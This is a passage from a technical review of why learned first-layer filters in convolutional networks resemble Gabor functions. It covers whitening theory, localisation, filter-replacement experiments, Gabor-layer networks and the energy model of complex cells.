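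This shows that those networks did not need the learned profile, but networks with larger filters might. A VGG network has 64 first-layer filters with 27 weights each. That many random filters measure every direction in the space of patches, so the next layers can generally recover what they need, even after a ReLU. AlexNet has 96 filters with 363 weights each, so random filters necessarily miss most directions, and measuring the wrong ones might do more harm.

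Chowers and Weiss also trained networks on randomly assigned labels. A network can learn these only by memorising the photographs, so features that help to recognise cats or lorries offer no particular advantage. The energy profiles still correlated at 0.90 to 0.96 with those of networks trained on true labels. Most of the profile must therefore come from something other than the labels' meaning.

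### Where the peak comes from

To find out what, Chowers and Weiss analysed a much simpler network. It has one layer of filters without a ReLU, and it averages their outputs over all positions to predict the label. Let $m_t$ be the strength of one principal component in the average filter after $t$ training steps, starting from zero. Let $\lambda$ be that component's standard deviation across image patches, $\eta$ the size of the training step, and $b$ the covariance between the component and the labels. Leaving out constants, each step changes $m$ as follows:

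$$m_{t+1}=m_t+\eta\,(b-\lambda^2 m_t)$$

Repeating this $t$ times gives

$$m_t=\frac{b}{\lambda^2}\left(1-(1-\eta\lambda^2)^t\right)$$

If the labels have no real relationship with the component, $b$ comes only from chance correlations in the training set. Components that vary more have larger chance covariances, so the typical size of $b$ is proportional to $\lambda$. One factor of $\lambda$ then cancels, and the sensitivity to the component is proportional to

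$$\frac{1-(1-\eta\lambda^2)^t}{\lambda}$$

The table works this out for three components with $\eta=0.005$.

| Training steps | Coarse pattern, λ = 10 | Middle pattern, λ = 1 | Fine pattern, λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.005 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.39 | 0.05 |
| 10,000 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 3.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 10.0 |

The network learns coarse patterns almost at once because they vary so much that each training step changes their weights a lot. Its final sensitivity to them is low because a large component needs only a small weight. Fine patterns would eventually get large weights, but learning them takes far longer. After 100 steps, the weight for the coarse pattern has stopped growing and the weight for the fine one has hardly started, so sensitivity is highest for the middle pattern, whether or not middle frequencies are useful.

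With unlimited training, the sensitivity becomes $1/\lambda$, which is whitening. In a real network, training stops earlier and whitens only the components that vary most. Atick and Redlich's theory also leaves the weakest components unwhitened, but does so because amplifying them would amplify noise.

The formula correlated at 0.90 or more with the profiles of trained networks, including 0.94 on CIFAR-10 and 0.90 for five networks trained on ImageNet. The correlation was about 0.10 for random starting weights. The formula had one adjustable parameter, the number of steps, which Chowers and Weiss chose to fit each network best. The chosen number need not match how long the network trained.

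Two further experiments are stronger evidence because they changed the conditions in the theory. In one, Chowers and Weiss sorted the CIFAR-10 images into classes by how strongly they contained a particular component, so the labels depended on it. The profiles from true and random labels then stopped agreeing, and for the fifteenth component their correlation fell to about zero. In the other, they amplified one component in every patch, and the learned profile changed as the formula predicts for an increase in the corresponding $\lambda$.

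The outputs of trained first layers also became less redundant. In the original images, colour values ten pixels apart had a correlation of more than 0.5. Random filters left this correlation almost unchanged, while learned filters reduced it to around 0.2, compared with zero for perfect whitening.

The theory still depends on the questionable assumption that different patches of the same image are uncorrelated. In photographs they are correlated, as the correlation of 0.5 across ten pixels shows. The formula's success in real networks is therefore partly an empirical finding that we would not expect from the proof alone.

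### Why the profile does not explain the stripes

An energy profile does not determine what the individual filters look like. Written with the matrix of filters $W$, it is

$$e_i^2=\frac{1}{K}\,u_i^{\top}W^{\top}W\,u_i$$

Rotating the set of filters leaves $W^{\top}W$ unchanged, as with the patch embeddings of transformers, so the profile stays the same too. The two-pixel example shows how different the filters can be. Rotating the whitening filters by 45 degrees gives the second row of this table:

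| | First filter | Second filter | Squared profile (sum, difference) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.51, 0.51 | 2.24, −2.24 | 0.26, 5.0 |
| Rotated | 1.94, −1.22 | −1.22, 1.94 | 0.26, 5.0 |

Each original filter spreads its weight evenly over both pixels, while each rotated filter puts most of its weight on one pixel and subtracts its neighbour, like a tiny centre-surround field. In a full patch, sets of extended gratings, centre-surround spots and Gabor-like filters can all have the same energy profile.

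The simple network also cannot explain why a real layer contains dozens of orientations. It averages all its outputs in the same way, so every filter receives the same update, and the filters differ only in their random starting weights.

In *Mechanism of feature learning in convolutional neural networks*, Beaglehole, Radhakrishnan and colleagues (2023) predict the whole of $W^{\top}W$, which also records how the components combine. They measured how the network's output changes when each pixel in a patch changes, multiplied these sensitivities for every pair of pixels, and averaged the results. In most layers of AlexNet, VGG and ResNet networks, this average correlated with $W^{\top}W$ at more than 0.9. Some agreement is guaranteed in the first layer, because pixels can affect the output only through $W$. But the correlation was lower before training, so this constraint does not fully explain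 it.

They also avoided the circularity by applying the same idea to a kernel machine, which makes predictions by comparing images with training examples and has no learned filters. They repeatedly trained it, measured its sensitivity to pixels, and used the result to reweight the patches. It developed edge-detecting patterns when trained on photographs of house numbers, and these patterns also detected edges in ImageNet photographs. This suggests that edge detection does not depend on the layers of a neural network. Like the energy profile, though, $W^{\top}W$ does not determine how the patterns are divided among individual filters.

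### Stripes without a location

A Gabor function has both an orientation and a location. A grating that fills the patch has no particular location, and a small round blob has no orientation. Existing theories of training can explain gratings or localised filters, but they do not easily explain filters that are both oriented and localised.

*A Theory of Contrastive Learning with Natural Images* (Torralba and Weiss, 2026) extends the work on whitening to contrastive learning, which needs no labels. The network receives two altered copies of each image and learns to give them similar outputs, while giving different images different outputs. Torralba and Weiss prove that, for simple alterations, the best filters in a small network are gratings.

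The network squares the output of each filter and averages it over the whole image. The result depends only on how much of each frequency the image contains, so shifting the image doesn't change it. A grating filter responds to a single frequency, and combining gratings with suitable weights whitens the outputs.

In experiments with 256 filters of 11×11 pixels, the filters became gratings, both on photographs and on several kinds of synthetic image. Replacing the squaring with a ReLU gave similar results. With colour images, each grating used one of three channels: grey, red against green, or blue against yellow. So a ReLU network trained on photographs does not necessarily develop Gabor-like filters.

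The exception was the more demanding alterations used in practice, which change the size and proportions of the crop and distort the colours. These led to much more localised filters, which Torralba and Weiss suggest give more similar outputs for the two copies. That seems plausible for changes of size. Enlarging an image by a fifth turns stripes of 0.25 cycles per pixel into stripes of 0.21, and a filter shaped like a long grating might barely respond to them. A filter with only a few bars responds to a wider range of frequencies, so it would be less affected.

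Some networks do not develop clear stripes. *Untrained CNNs Exceed Backpropagation in V1 Alignment at High Evaluation Resolution* (2026) compares small networks trained on CIFAR-10 using four learning rules. Their first-layer filters show patches of contrasting colour rather than oriented bars. A measure of how strongly one frequency dominates a filter averages 1.99 after ordinary training and 1.73 without training, a difference smaller than the standard deviations of about 0.5. The untrained filters also show colour patches, so training may not be the cause.

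### What makes filters local

The best evidence on localisation comes from an experiment that changed the images but kept their covariance the same. In *Data-driven emergence of convolutional structure in neural networks*, Ingrosso and Goldt (2022) generated artificial 28×28 images with smooth random variations, then increased the contrast to turn these variations into regions with sharp edges. A network with 100 hidden units had to distinguish images with fine structure from images with coarser structure. Each unit received every pixel, so the architecture did not force any unit to be local.

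They measured localisation by the inverse participation ratio of the weights:

$$\frac{\sum_i w_i^4}{\left(\sum_i w_i^2\right)^2}$$

The measure of localisation equals 1 if a unit uses a single pixel and $1/784$ if it uses all 784 pixels equally. About half the units became localised, and the others learned wave-like patterns. When Ingrosso and Goldt trained the same network on Gaussian images with the same covariance but no sharp edges, it learned the task almost as well, but none of the units became localised.

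This result rules out any explanation of localisation in that network that uses only the covariance. Such theories, including the formula for the energy profile, make the same prediction for both kinds of image, but the filters differed. The difference must come from statistics beyond the covariance, such as those that make edges sharp. Localisation in that network also did not require a limit on wiring, since every unit had access to the whole image. Convolutional networks trained on a one-dimensional version of the task learned similar local filters whether the filters could span 9 pixels or 59.

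Lufkin, Saxe and Grant (2025), in *Nonlinear dynamics of localization in neural receptive fields*, worked out how this can happen for a single unit with a ReLU. Early in training, the push on each weight depends on the correlation $a$ between its pixel and the unit's weighted sum. The form of that dependence comes from the distribution of pixel values:

$$\text{Gaussian pixels: } \sqrt{2/\pi}\;a \qquad\qquad \text{pixels that are always }{+1}\text{ or }{-1}\text{: } \operatorname{erf}\!\left(\frac{a}{\sqrt{2(1-a^2)}}\right)$$

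Here erf is the error function, an S-shaped curve. If one pixel has a correlation of 0.2 and another has 0.8, the pushes for Gaussian pixels are 0.16 and 0.64, so the ratio stays at four to one. For two-valued pixels they are 0.16 and 0.82, a ratio of about five to one. Neighbouring pixels tend to have similar correlations with the sum, so a region that happens to start with higher correlations keeps increasing its lead over the rest. In simulations with two-valued pixels, the theory predicted the exact position of the final peak for 26 of 28 random starts.

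More generally, Lufkin and colleagues found that units became localised when the excess kurtosis of individual pixel values was clearly negative, but not when it was clearly positive. The two-valued pixels have an excess kurtosis of −2, the lowest possible. ICA, however, also found localised filters in data with an excess kurtosis of 7.66, so ICA and this kind of network training can produce localised filters by different mechanisms.

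It isn't clear which mechanism applies to photographs. Ricci and colleagues followed three networks as they trained on ImageNet and found that the excess kurtosis of the first-layer outputs rose sharply between 1,000 and 10,000 training steps, as AlexNet's Gabor-like filters appeared. In Ingrosso and Goldt's artificial task, the excess kurtosis of the units' weighted sums fell as their weights became localised. The rise on ImageNet is what we would expect from ICA. But the filters could also have formed for some other reason and caused the rise themselves, since edge detectors give mostly weak and occasionally strong outputs on photographs however they arose.

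Lufkin and colleagues also showed that the kurtosis of the outputs can be misleading. With one artificial distribution, the kurtosis was infinite, yet the unit learned a plain wave.

A more direct test would train AlexNet on photographs altered so that each component grating keeps its strength but moves to a random position. The altered photographs would have the same average frequency content as ordinary ones but no sharp edges. If the filters became extended gratings, sharp edges would be a likely cause of localisation in real networks too.

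Orientation remains the larger gap in this line of work. Lufkin and colleagues report that their units do not become selective for orientation or phase. In simulation, filtering the input with a centre-surround pattern, as the retina does, gave the fields separate positive and negative regions, though this was difficult to analyse. They point to a theory by Karklin and Simoncelli that ties orientation selectivity to noise in a population of neurons, but this would bring back a biological constraint that first-layer units don't have. Ricci and colleagues, who wrote after all of this work except the contrastive theory, still call the emergence of Gabor filters in trained networks a key question for theory.

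### What a shared shape says about a shared cause

Oriented, localised filters emerge from ICA, from sparse coding, from a spiking model with many of V1's constraints, and from image classifiers with almost none of them. The constraints are therefore not necessary for learning filters of this shape. They may still produce the shape in the brain, because spikes use a lot of energy and animals, unlike classifiers, benefit from firing fewer of them.

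A good Gabor fit is only weak evidence for any one explanation, because most of them predict it. Suppose 90% of systems that keep their activity low learn Gabor-like filters, and 80% of other systems do too. If both kinds of system were equally likely beforehand, finding such filters would raise the probability that a system keeps its activity low from 50% to only 53%.

The successful methods all learn from photographs and involve a nonlinearity. Whitening is also common among them. ICA whitens its input first, Zylberberg and colleagues used the whitening filter from Olshausen and Field's work, and Ruslim and colleagues used a centre-surround filter with a similar effect. Classifiers learn to whiten approximately during training. Photographs, whitening and a nonlinearity are not enough, however, because the contrastive networks with simple alterations had all three and learned gratings.

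Edges in photographs are probably the closest thing to a shared cause of oriented filters, provided that the training goal and architecture let the network use the edges' location. This would explain why classifiers and models of V1 can learn similar filters without sharing metabolic constraints. It would also make the similarity better evidence about photographs than about either system.

Comparing the whole range of filter shapes can distinguish theories that a single Gabor fit cannot. Olshausen and Field's original method produced oriented fields, but they did not fully match those measured in V1. Zylberberg and colleagues describe a later version by Rehn and Sommer that limits the number of active units instead of their average activity. This version also learned the small unoriented fields and long edge detectors found in V1, and its range of shapes quantitatively matched the recordings.

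## Does the fitted filter do the same work in the network as the learned one?

An error in a filter's weights can grow or shrink when the filter is applied to an image, and again in the layers above, so a close fit does not guarantee that the network will behave the same way. The direct test is to swap the fitted filters into the network. The most thorough tests so far replaced filters from other layers, and many related experiments trained the network with the new filters already in place, so neither gives much evidence about a learned first layer.

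### Weight error and response error

Let $w$ be the learned weights, $g$ the fitted ones and $x$ a patch of the image. The two filters' responses to that patch differ by $(w-g)^{\top}x$. The variance of this difference across many patches, divided by the variance of the learned filter's own responses, is the relative response error:

$$\frac{(w-g)^{\top}C\,(w-g)}{w^{\top}C\,w}$$

Here $C$ is the pixel covariance matrix, which records how strongly each pair of pixels varies together. Leaving out $C$ gives the relative weight error, which equals $1-R^2$ if the learned weights sum to zero.

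The toy filter with −1, 0, 1 in every row shows how much the two errors can differ. Suppose neighbouring pixels in a row correlate at 0.9 and pixels two apart at 0.81. The table compares two errors of the same size.

| Error added to each row | Weight error | Response error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10, 0.10, 0.10 | 1.5% | 22% |
| 0.07, −0.14, 0.07 | 1.5% | 0.6% |

Pixels in a small patch mostly brighten and darken together, so the three errors in the first row add up, while those in the second row nearly cancel. Both fits have the same R², so R² can't be used to distinguish them.

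Principal components make the reason clearer. If $w_i$ and $g_i$ are the strengths of component $i$ in the two filters, and $\lambda_i^2$ is that component's variance across patches, the response error becomes

$$\frac{\sum_i \lambda_i^2\,(w_i-g_i)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2\,w_i^2}$$

Each squared error is multiplied by the variance of the component it falls on. For a filter that consists of one component, a weight error of 5 per cent becomes a response error of 500 per cent if it falls entirely on a component with 100 times the variance of the filter's own. The typical error in the response is then more than twice as large as the typical response. If the weight error falls entirely on a component with a hundredth of the variance, the response error is 0.05 per cent.

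As the energy profiles showed, training leaves first-layer filters fairly insensitive to coarse patterns, which vary most in photographs. A fit that adds even a little sensitivity to these patterns can therefore change the responses a lot. An even Gabor function whose weights don't sum to zero adds such sensitivity. Smoothing away a filter's fine irregularities usually changes the responses much less.

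Ordinary least squares minimises the response error only for images whose pixels vary equally and independently, such as white noise. For photographs, a researcher can estimate $C$ from the training images and minimise $(w-g)^{\top}C\,(w-g)$ instead. Denton and colleagues' weighting by image statistics followed the same principle.

(Covariance ignores the average brightness of the images. A fit with the wrong sum also shifts the filter's average response, but changing the constant that the layer adds before the ReLU can cancel that shift.)

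### From responses to predictions

Even the response error doesn't determine how the network's predictions change. If the learned filter gives −3 and the fitted one −2, the ReLU turns both into zero and the error disappears. If they give −0.5 and 0.5, the error is the same size, but the ReLU outputs 0.5 for the fitted filter and zero for the learned one.

Later layers may depend heavily on one filter and hardly use another. Errors in different filters can also reinforce each other. For example, if every fitted filter responds slightly too strongly to bright patches, the next layer receives the same error from all of them. A replacement test measures the combined effect of these factors.

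### Eight shapes for thousands of filters

The best-documented replacement tests use networks with depthwise convolutions. Unlike an ordinary filter, a depthwise filter acts on a single channel, and a separate step then mixes the channels at each position. Each depthwise filter is therefore one small two-dimensional array of weights, even deep inside the network, which makes the filters easy to compare.

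The "master key filters hypothesis", from *The Master Key Filters Hypothesis* (2025), holds that such filters tend towards a common set of shapes whatever the dataset, architecture or layer. Babaiee, Kiasari and colleagues (2025), in *The Quest for Universal Master Key Filters in DS-CNNs*, tried to reduce that set to a minimum. They trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it, to squeeze each 7×7 filter into a single number. Decoding 50 evenly spaced numbers gave them 50 candidate shapes. They then replaced every depthwise filter in a trained network by

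$$a f'+b$$

where $f'$ is one of the candidates. For each filter, least squares chose the candidate, the scale $a$ and the constant $b$.

Next they removed candidates one at a time, always choosing the one whose removal reduced accuracy least. They then ran a second search among the ten best candidates and some close variants, and ended with eight shapes. The table gives the percentage of ImageNet photographs that each network classified correctly, with no retraining after the replacement.

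| | ConvNeXt V2 Tiny | ConvNeXt V2 Huge | HorNet Tiny |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of filters replaced | 6,624 | 49,632 | 11,488 |
| Original filters | 83.0% | 86.3% | 82.3% |
| 50 evenly spaced shapes | 75.4% | 84.0% | 79.4% |
| 10 evenly spaced shapes | 1.0% | 2.0% | 66.3% |
| 8 selected shapes | 76.7% | 82.8% | 76.0% |
| 8 random shapes | 0.10% | 0.09% | 0.96% |

Reducing thousands of filters to eight selected shapes lowered ConvNeXt V2 Tiny's accuracy by 6.3 percentage points. The search for these shapes used only that network, so the result for HorNet, which has a rather different design, is good evidence that the shapes are not specific to ConvNeXt V2 Tiny.

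Removing candidates also shows that weight error and accuracy can change separately. Each filter gets its nearest candidate, so removing candidates cannot reduce the weight error, yet accuracy stayed fairly stable until about ten remained. Much of the extra error was evidently in places where it did little harm. In contrast, ten evenly spaced shapes reduced ConvNeXt V2 Tiny to 1 per cent accuracy, so a few missing shapes can ruin a network.

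The random shapes are a weak control. With them, the network's accuracy was 0.10 per cent, the same as guessing among 1,000 classes. But if the random shapes were white noise, the nearest of eight would typically account for less than a tenth of the variance in a 7×7 filter. The network may have failed only because the replacements were so far from the originals. A fairer control would use shapes that differ from the original filters by as much as the selected ones do.

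### Replacing the eight shapes by formulas

The eight shapes are still averages of learned weights, and they have irregularities. In *Modelling and analysis of the 8 filters*, Lindeberg, Babaiee and Kiasari (2025) replaced the shapes with formulas from the Gaussian-derivative family. The last column of the table gives the share of ConvNeXt V2 Tiny's filters that they assigned to each type.

| Filters | Appearance | Model | Share |
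|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | Small edge detectors, centred about half a pixel off the middle | Difference between neighbouring pixels, after blurring | 10% |
| 5–6 | Larger edge detectors, one vertical and one horizontal | Difference between pixels two apart, after blurring | 13% |
| 7 | A bright centre with a weak dark surround | Sharpening filter | 14% |
| 8 | A small blob | Gaussian | 63% |

The blurring is very slight, often with a width of about 0.6 pixels. At that size, values read off a continuous Gaussian curve are a poor approximation, so the models use a version of the Gaussian designed for a pixel grid:

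$$T(n;\sigma)=e^{-\sigma^2}I_n(\sigma^2)$$

Here $n$ is the distance from the centre in whole pixels and $I_n$ is a modified Bessel function.

Lindeberg and colleagues chose the widths in six ways. Four minimise the absolute or squared difference between the fitted and learned weights. The other two match the filters' spatial spread, measured as the variance of pixel position, with each pixel counted in proportion to the size of its weight. A stray weight three pixels from the centre adds nine times as much to this variance as the same weight one pixel from the centre, so the researchers reduced the influence of the outer pixels. For the blob, the unadjusted variance was 2.4. Subtracting the filter's background level brought it to 0.7, and reducing the outer pixels' influence brought it to 0.15.

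They then repeated the replacement in ConvNeXt V2 Tiny with each set of formulas, again without retraining.

| How the widths were chosen | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| A: match spread, using formulas for continuous functions | 64.0% |
| B: match spread, calculated on the pixel grid | 65.7% |
| C1: minimise absolute error, separate widths in the two directions | 62.7% |
| C2: minimise absolute error, one width | 61.0% |
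| D1: minimise squared error, separate widths in the two directions | 62.3% |
| D2: minimise squared error, one width | 63.8% |

Accuracy was about 83 per cent with the original filters, and the best set of formulas lowered it by around 17 percentage points. Reducing the filters to eight learned shapes accounts for 6 of those points, and replacing the shapes with formulas accounts for the other 11. The formulas keep much of what the network needs, but the irregularities they remove clearly contributed to its accuracy.

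Method B beat the best of the four methods that minimise weight error by 1.9 points. More surprisingly, the network did 1.5 points worse with D1 than with D2, even though D1's squared error can never be larger, since D1 can use equal widths if those fit best. D1 set the vertical width of filter 4 to zero, which confines the model to a single row of pixels. This may have fit the learned weights a little too closely, but the experiment doesn't show which filter caused the loss. With absolute error instead of squared error, the more flexible method did better.

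The theory allows for weight error to be a bad guide to accuracy, but this experiment does not test that cleanly. Before the fitting, Lindeberg and colleagues scaled filters 1 to 6 to give a response of 1 to a steady ramp in brightness, and then held that scale fixed. Pixels far from the centre have more influence on the response to a ramp, so stray outer weights could distort the scale and, with it, the best-fitting width. Lindeberg and colleagues note that searching over more parameters might have given a better fit.

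The replacement step also minimised a different error. It fitted 6,624 individual filters with a free scale and constant, while D1 and D2 minimised the error for only eight shapes at a fixed scale. A set of formulas could do well at one task and badly at the other. Settling this would require the weight error and the response error that each method left in the actual network.

### Why these results do not describe a first layer

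None of the replaced filters acts directly on pixels. They are all in the 18 depthwise layers above ConvNeXt V2's first layer. The first layer, which is not depthwise and moves across the image in steps of four pixels, was not replaced.

Changing so many layers at once also makes the loss hard to interpret, because each layer receives inputs that the layers below have already distorted. If every layer reduced accuracy by the same proportion, a fall from 83.0 to 65.7 per cent would mean a reduction of only 1.3 per cent per layer. The damage is probably less even, and one sensitive layer could account for much of it.

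The mixture of shapes is different too. Nearly two thirds of the filters are blobs with no orientation, and the edge detectors are all horizontal or vertical. The network can combine their outputs to detect other angles, but we can't tell from the study how well a Gabor function would replace an oblique, striped filter in AlexNet.

### What retraining conceals

Both groups also trained networks with the eight shapes built in. They froze the depthwise filters and let the other weights adapt over 300 passes through ImageNet. The table compares the results for ConvNeXt V2 Tiny with and without retraining.

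| Depthwise filters | Replaced, no retraining | Frozen, rest of the network trained |
|---|---|---|
| Eight learned shapes | 76.7% | 82.7% |
| Eight formulas from method B | 65.7% | 82.5% |

An ordinary network whose filters could all change reached 82.8 per cent under the same training. The difference between the two rows has shrunk from 11 points to about 0.2. The second column shows that a good network can be built on these formulas, but not that they do what the learned filters did, because the rest of the network had time to adapt and use them differently.

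This kind of evidence is even weaker for a first layer, because deep networks on CIFAR-10 did practically as well with a frozen random first layer. If random filters pass the test, passing it isn't evidence for Gabor functions in particular. Babaiee and colleagues tested random shapes only without retraining, so we don't know how well ConvNeXt would have done if it had been retrained with random shapes frozen in place.

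The frozen networks also started with information from trained networks. Lindeberg and colleagues used a fully trained network to choose one of the eight types for each filter. They took the starting values of the frozen networks' other weights from a network with ordinary filters that had learned to fill in missing parts of images.

Frozen filters can also give higher accuracy than learned ones. On Oxford Flowers, which has only 2,040 training photographs, Babaiee and colleagues found that a small ConvNeXt reached 77.7 per cent with the eight frozen shapes and 66.0 per cent with filters it learned. Given that difference, the frozen shapes can hardly have been doing the same work as the learned filters they replaced.

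### Networks with built-in Gabor filters

Other researchers skip the fitting and build Gabor functions into the network from the start. In some designs the filters stay fixed, while in others training adjusts their frequency, width and phase but keeps them Gabor functions.

Alekseev and Bobe (2019), in *GaborNet*, gave AlexNet an adjustable Gabor first layer. Sarwar, Panda and Roy (2017), in *Gabor Filter Assisted Energy Efficient Fast Learning Convolutional Neural Networks*, used fixed Gabor filters to save energy during training. Their small network for handwritten digits had six first-layer filters, oriented 30 degrees apart. The table also includes two results from *Gabor Layers Enhance Network Robustness*, where the first three layers of VGG16 were adjustable Gabor layers.

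| Network and images | Gabor layers | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy with Gabor layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, ImageNet | First, adjustable | 56.68% | 56.01% |
| Small network, handwritten digits | First, fixed | 99.09% | 98.47% |
| Small network, handwritten digits | Both convolutional layers, fixed | 99.09% | 93.24% |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | First three, adjustable | 92.03% | 91.35% |
| VGG16, CIFAR-100 | First three, adjustable | 67.54% | 64.49% |

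A Gabor first layer reduces accuracy only slightly in these networks, but the loss can be large relative to the baseline. For the digits, the error rate rose from 0.91 to 1.53 per cent, an increase of about two-thirds. Fixing both convolutional layers reduced accuracy much more. That left only one trainable layer above them, so the network had less opportunity to compensate.

A Gabor layer can help on smaller sets of images. Alekseev and Bobe trained a network to tell dogs from cats, using 70 per cent of a set of 25,000 images for training and the rest for testing. After 90 passes through the training images, it scored 79 per cent with a Gabor layer and 73 per cent without. On ImageNet, the Gabor version of AlexNet was about two points ahead partway through training, but the ordinary version caught up and finished slightly ahead. Gabor functions may therefore be a good starting point that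 a network with enough data can improve on.

### Robustness

Networks with similar accuracy on ordinary photographs can differ when the images are altered. An adversarial attack searches for tiny pixel changes that alter the network's answer. *Gabor Layers Enhance Network Robustness* measured accuracy under such attacks. When no pixel could change by more than 8 of its 255 brightness steps, Gabor layers raised the accuracy of VGG16 from 23.6 to 30.1 per cent on CIFAR-10, and from 5.8 to 14.6 per cent on photographs of house numbers. But the accuracy of another network, WideResNet, stayed at about 1 per cent on the house numbers.

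If the learned filters were already Gabor functions in every way that mattered, requiring them to be Gabor functions should have changed nothing. The improvement suggests that the two sets of filters work differently, even though their ordinary accuracy is similar. However, the layers also differ in their order of operations. The Gabor layer in this study applies every filter to each channel separately, then applies a ReLU, then mixes the channels, whereas an ordinary layer mixes the channels before its ReLU. Isolating the effect of the Gabor shape would require a network with the Gabor layer's arrangement but unrestricted filters.

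The study attributes the benefit to reduced amplification. A layer's Lipschitz constant is the largest factor by which it can magnify a change in its input, and in most cases it was smaller for the Gabor layers. To reduce it further, the researchers rewarded narrower envelopes during training. This helped most on handwritten digits, where under one strength of attack ordinary filters gave 4.4 per cent, Gabor filters 7.9 per cent and Gabor filters with the reward 22.7 per cent. But if the envelope keeps narrowing, a Gabor function becomes a single bright pixel with no stripes. At least part of the benefit therefore seems to come from limiting amplification rather than from being Gabor-like.

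Fixed filters have given similar benefits. Evans, Malhotra and Bowers (2021), in *Biological convolutions improve DNN robustness to noise and generalisation*, found that fixed banks of Gabor filters made networks more tolerant of noise and raised accuracy by around 20 to 30 per cent on unfamiliar kinds of test image. VOneNets, the starting point for *Explicitly Modeling Pre-Cortical Vision with a Neuro-Inspired Front-End Improves CNN Robustness* (2024), place a fixed Gabor bank based on V1 data in front of an ordinary network. They resist adversarial attacks and common kinds of image damage better than ordinary networks do, but they also add random noise to the filters' responses, so the Gabor functions may not account for all of the improvement. Freeman (2026), in *Making neural networks more neural*, describes a network by Kang and colleagues with receptive fields wired into its first layer.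 After training on photographs, it also did well on sketches, while conventional networks did not.

All these experiments show that a network can work well with Gabor filters, sometimes better than with learned ones. They cannot show that learned filters are Gabor functions, because none of them compares the two inside the same trained network.

### A replacement test for the first layer

A test of the first layer itself would start with a trained network, such as AlexNet, and replace its first-layer filters with the fitted ones, leaving every other weight unchanged. If the network uses batch normalisation, its stored averages should also stay the same, since recalculating them is a mild form of retraining. The constants added before the ReLU could reasonably be adjusted to preserve each filter's average response, because this takes no training.

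Five replacements would separate the possible causes of a loss:

| Replacement for a learned filter | What the loss of accuracy measures |
|---|---|
| Zeros | How much the network needs the filter |
| The learned spatial pattern in its best single colour direction | The cost of simplifying the colours |
| A fitted Gabor function in the same colour direction | The additional cost of simplifying the pattern |
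| The filter plus a random error, with the same weight error as the Gabor fit | The cost of any error of that size in the weights |
| The filter plus a random error, with the same response error as the Gabor fit | The cost of any error of that size in the responses |

The test also sets the filter to zero for comparison, because a network that barely uses a filter will perform about as well with any replacement. A loss of 0.1 points with the fitted filter suggests that it does the learned filter's work if deleting the filter loses 5 points, but not if deleting it also loses only 0.1.

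The last two rows are the matched-error controls missing from the earlier studies. Each uses the filter $w+r$, where $r$ is a random pattern scaled so that $r^{\top}r$ or $r^{\top}C\,r$ equals the corresponding error of the Gabor fit. Repeating this with many random patterns shows how much the loss varies by chance. A further control, $2w-g$, needs no random numbers. It has exactly the same error as the Gabor fit on both measures, but it exaggerates the filter's irregularities instead of removing them. For example, if a learned weight is 0.50 and the fitted one is 0.45, this control uses 0.55.

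Replacing one filter at a time with its fitted Gabor function shows which filters the function describes well enough for the network to work as before. Many of these replacements will change the network too little to affect its accuracy, so the test should also record how much the output probabilities change and how many predictions differ. If a replacement corrects 200 predictions and makes 200 others wrong, accuracy stays the same even though 400 predictions have changed.

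All the filters should then be replaced together. When only one is wrong, similar filters may compensate for it, but they can't when all of them are wrong in the same way. The joint loss could therefore be much larger than the sum of the individual losses.

If the Gabor functions do clearly less damage than random errors with the same response error, they preserve something that the network uses. If the damage is about the same, the network needs only a close enough approximation, and another formula with an equally small response error would probably work just as well.

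## Do network units behave like the energy model of complex cells?

A first-layer filter followed by a ReLU can behave like a simple cell, because it responds to one polarity at one position. Complex cells tolerate changes in both polarity and position. The energy model explains how two filters could produce that tolerance, but it squares their outputs, and ordinary networks have no squaring step. Ordinary networks can combine ReLUs, filters of opposite sign and pooling, which can approximate the model fairly well for some stripe widths but fail completely for others.

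### Two filters and a sum of squares

Adelson and Bergen (1985), in *Spatiotemporal energy models for the perception of motion*, treated a film as a pattern in space and time, in which the speed and direction of movement appear as a slant. To detect the slant, their model applies quadrature pairs of filters, then squares and adds the two outputs of each pair. The same calculation works for a still image, without the time dimension.

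Suppose the two filters are Gabor functions whose phases differ by 90 degrees, and the image is a grating at their preferred orientation and frequency. If $\varphi$ is the phase of the grating, one filter responds with $a\cos\varphi$ and the other with $a\sin\varphi$. The sum of their squares is

$$a^2\cos^2\varphi+a^2\sin^2\varphi=a^2$$

The model's output doesn't depend on the phase $\varphi$. It therefore doesn't change when the grating shifts by a quarter of a cycle, which changes $\varphi$ by 90 degrees, or reverses polarity, which changes $\varphi$ by 180 degrees. The output is still selective for orientation, because $a$ shrinks when the grating rotates away from the preferred orientation. The two filters can have any phases that are 90 degrees apart, so the model doesn't require the separate even and odd classes that Field and Tolhurst failed to find in cats.

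The derivation assumes that both filters respond with the same strength $a$. Gabor functions with few cycles break this assumption because the even filter's weights don't sum to zero. With a fifth of a cycle per envelope width, the even filter responds about 9 per cent more strongly than the odd one to a grating of their own frequency, and the energy varies with phase by a factor of 1.2. With a tenth of a cycle, the energy varies by a factor of 7.

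Gaussian derivatives have a related problem. The responses of a first and a second derivative to a grating are always 90 degrees apart in phase, but the ratio of the second's amplitude to the first's is proportional to the grating's frequency. If the amplitudes match at one frequency, the energy at twice that frequency varies with phase by a factor of 4.

Squaring also means that doubling the contrast quadruples the response. Taking the square root of the energy avoids this and gives $a$, known as the modulus.

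### What ReLUs can do instead

A ReLU keeps only the positive half of each response. Adding two rectified filters with opposite signs gives

$$\max(0,a\cos\varphi)+\max(0,-a\cos\varphi)=a\,|\cos\varphi|$$

This sum is the same for both polarities, but it falls to zero at 90 degrees. Adding a second opposite-sign pair, in quadrature with the first, gives $a\,(|\cos\varphi|+|\sin\varphi|)$. The table compares the responses for $a=1$.

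| Phase of the grating | 0° | 45° | 90° | 135° | 180° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One rectified filter | 1 | 0.71 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Two filters of opposite sign | 1 | 0.71 | 0 | 0.71 | 1 |
| Four filters, 90° apart | 1 | 1.41 | 1 | 1.41 | 1 |
| Energy model | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The four-filter sum stays between 1 and 1.41, within about 17 per cent of the midpoint. Eight evenly spaced phases reduce this variation to 4 per cent. Even three phases 120 degrees apart do better than four, at 7 per cent, because their peaks interleave instead of coinciding with one another's zeros.

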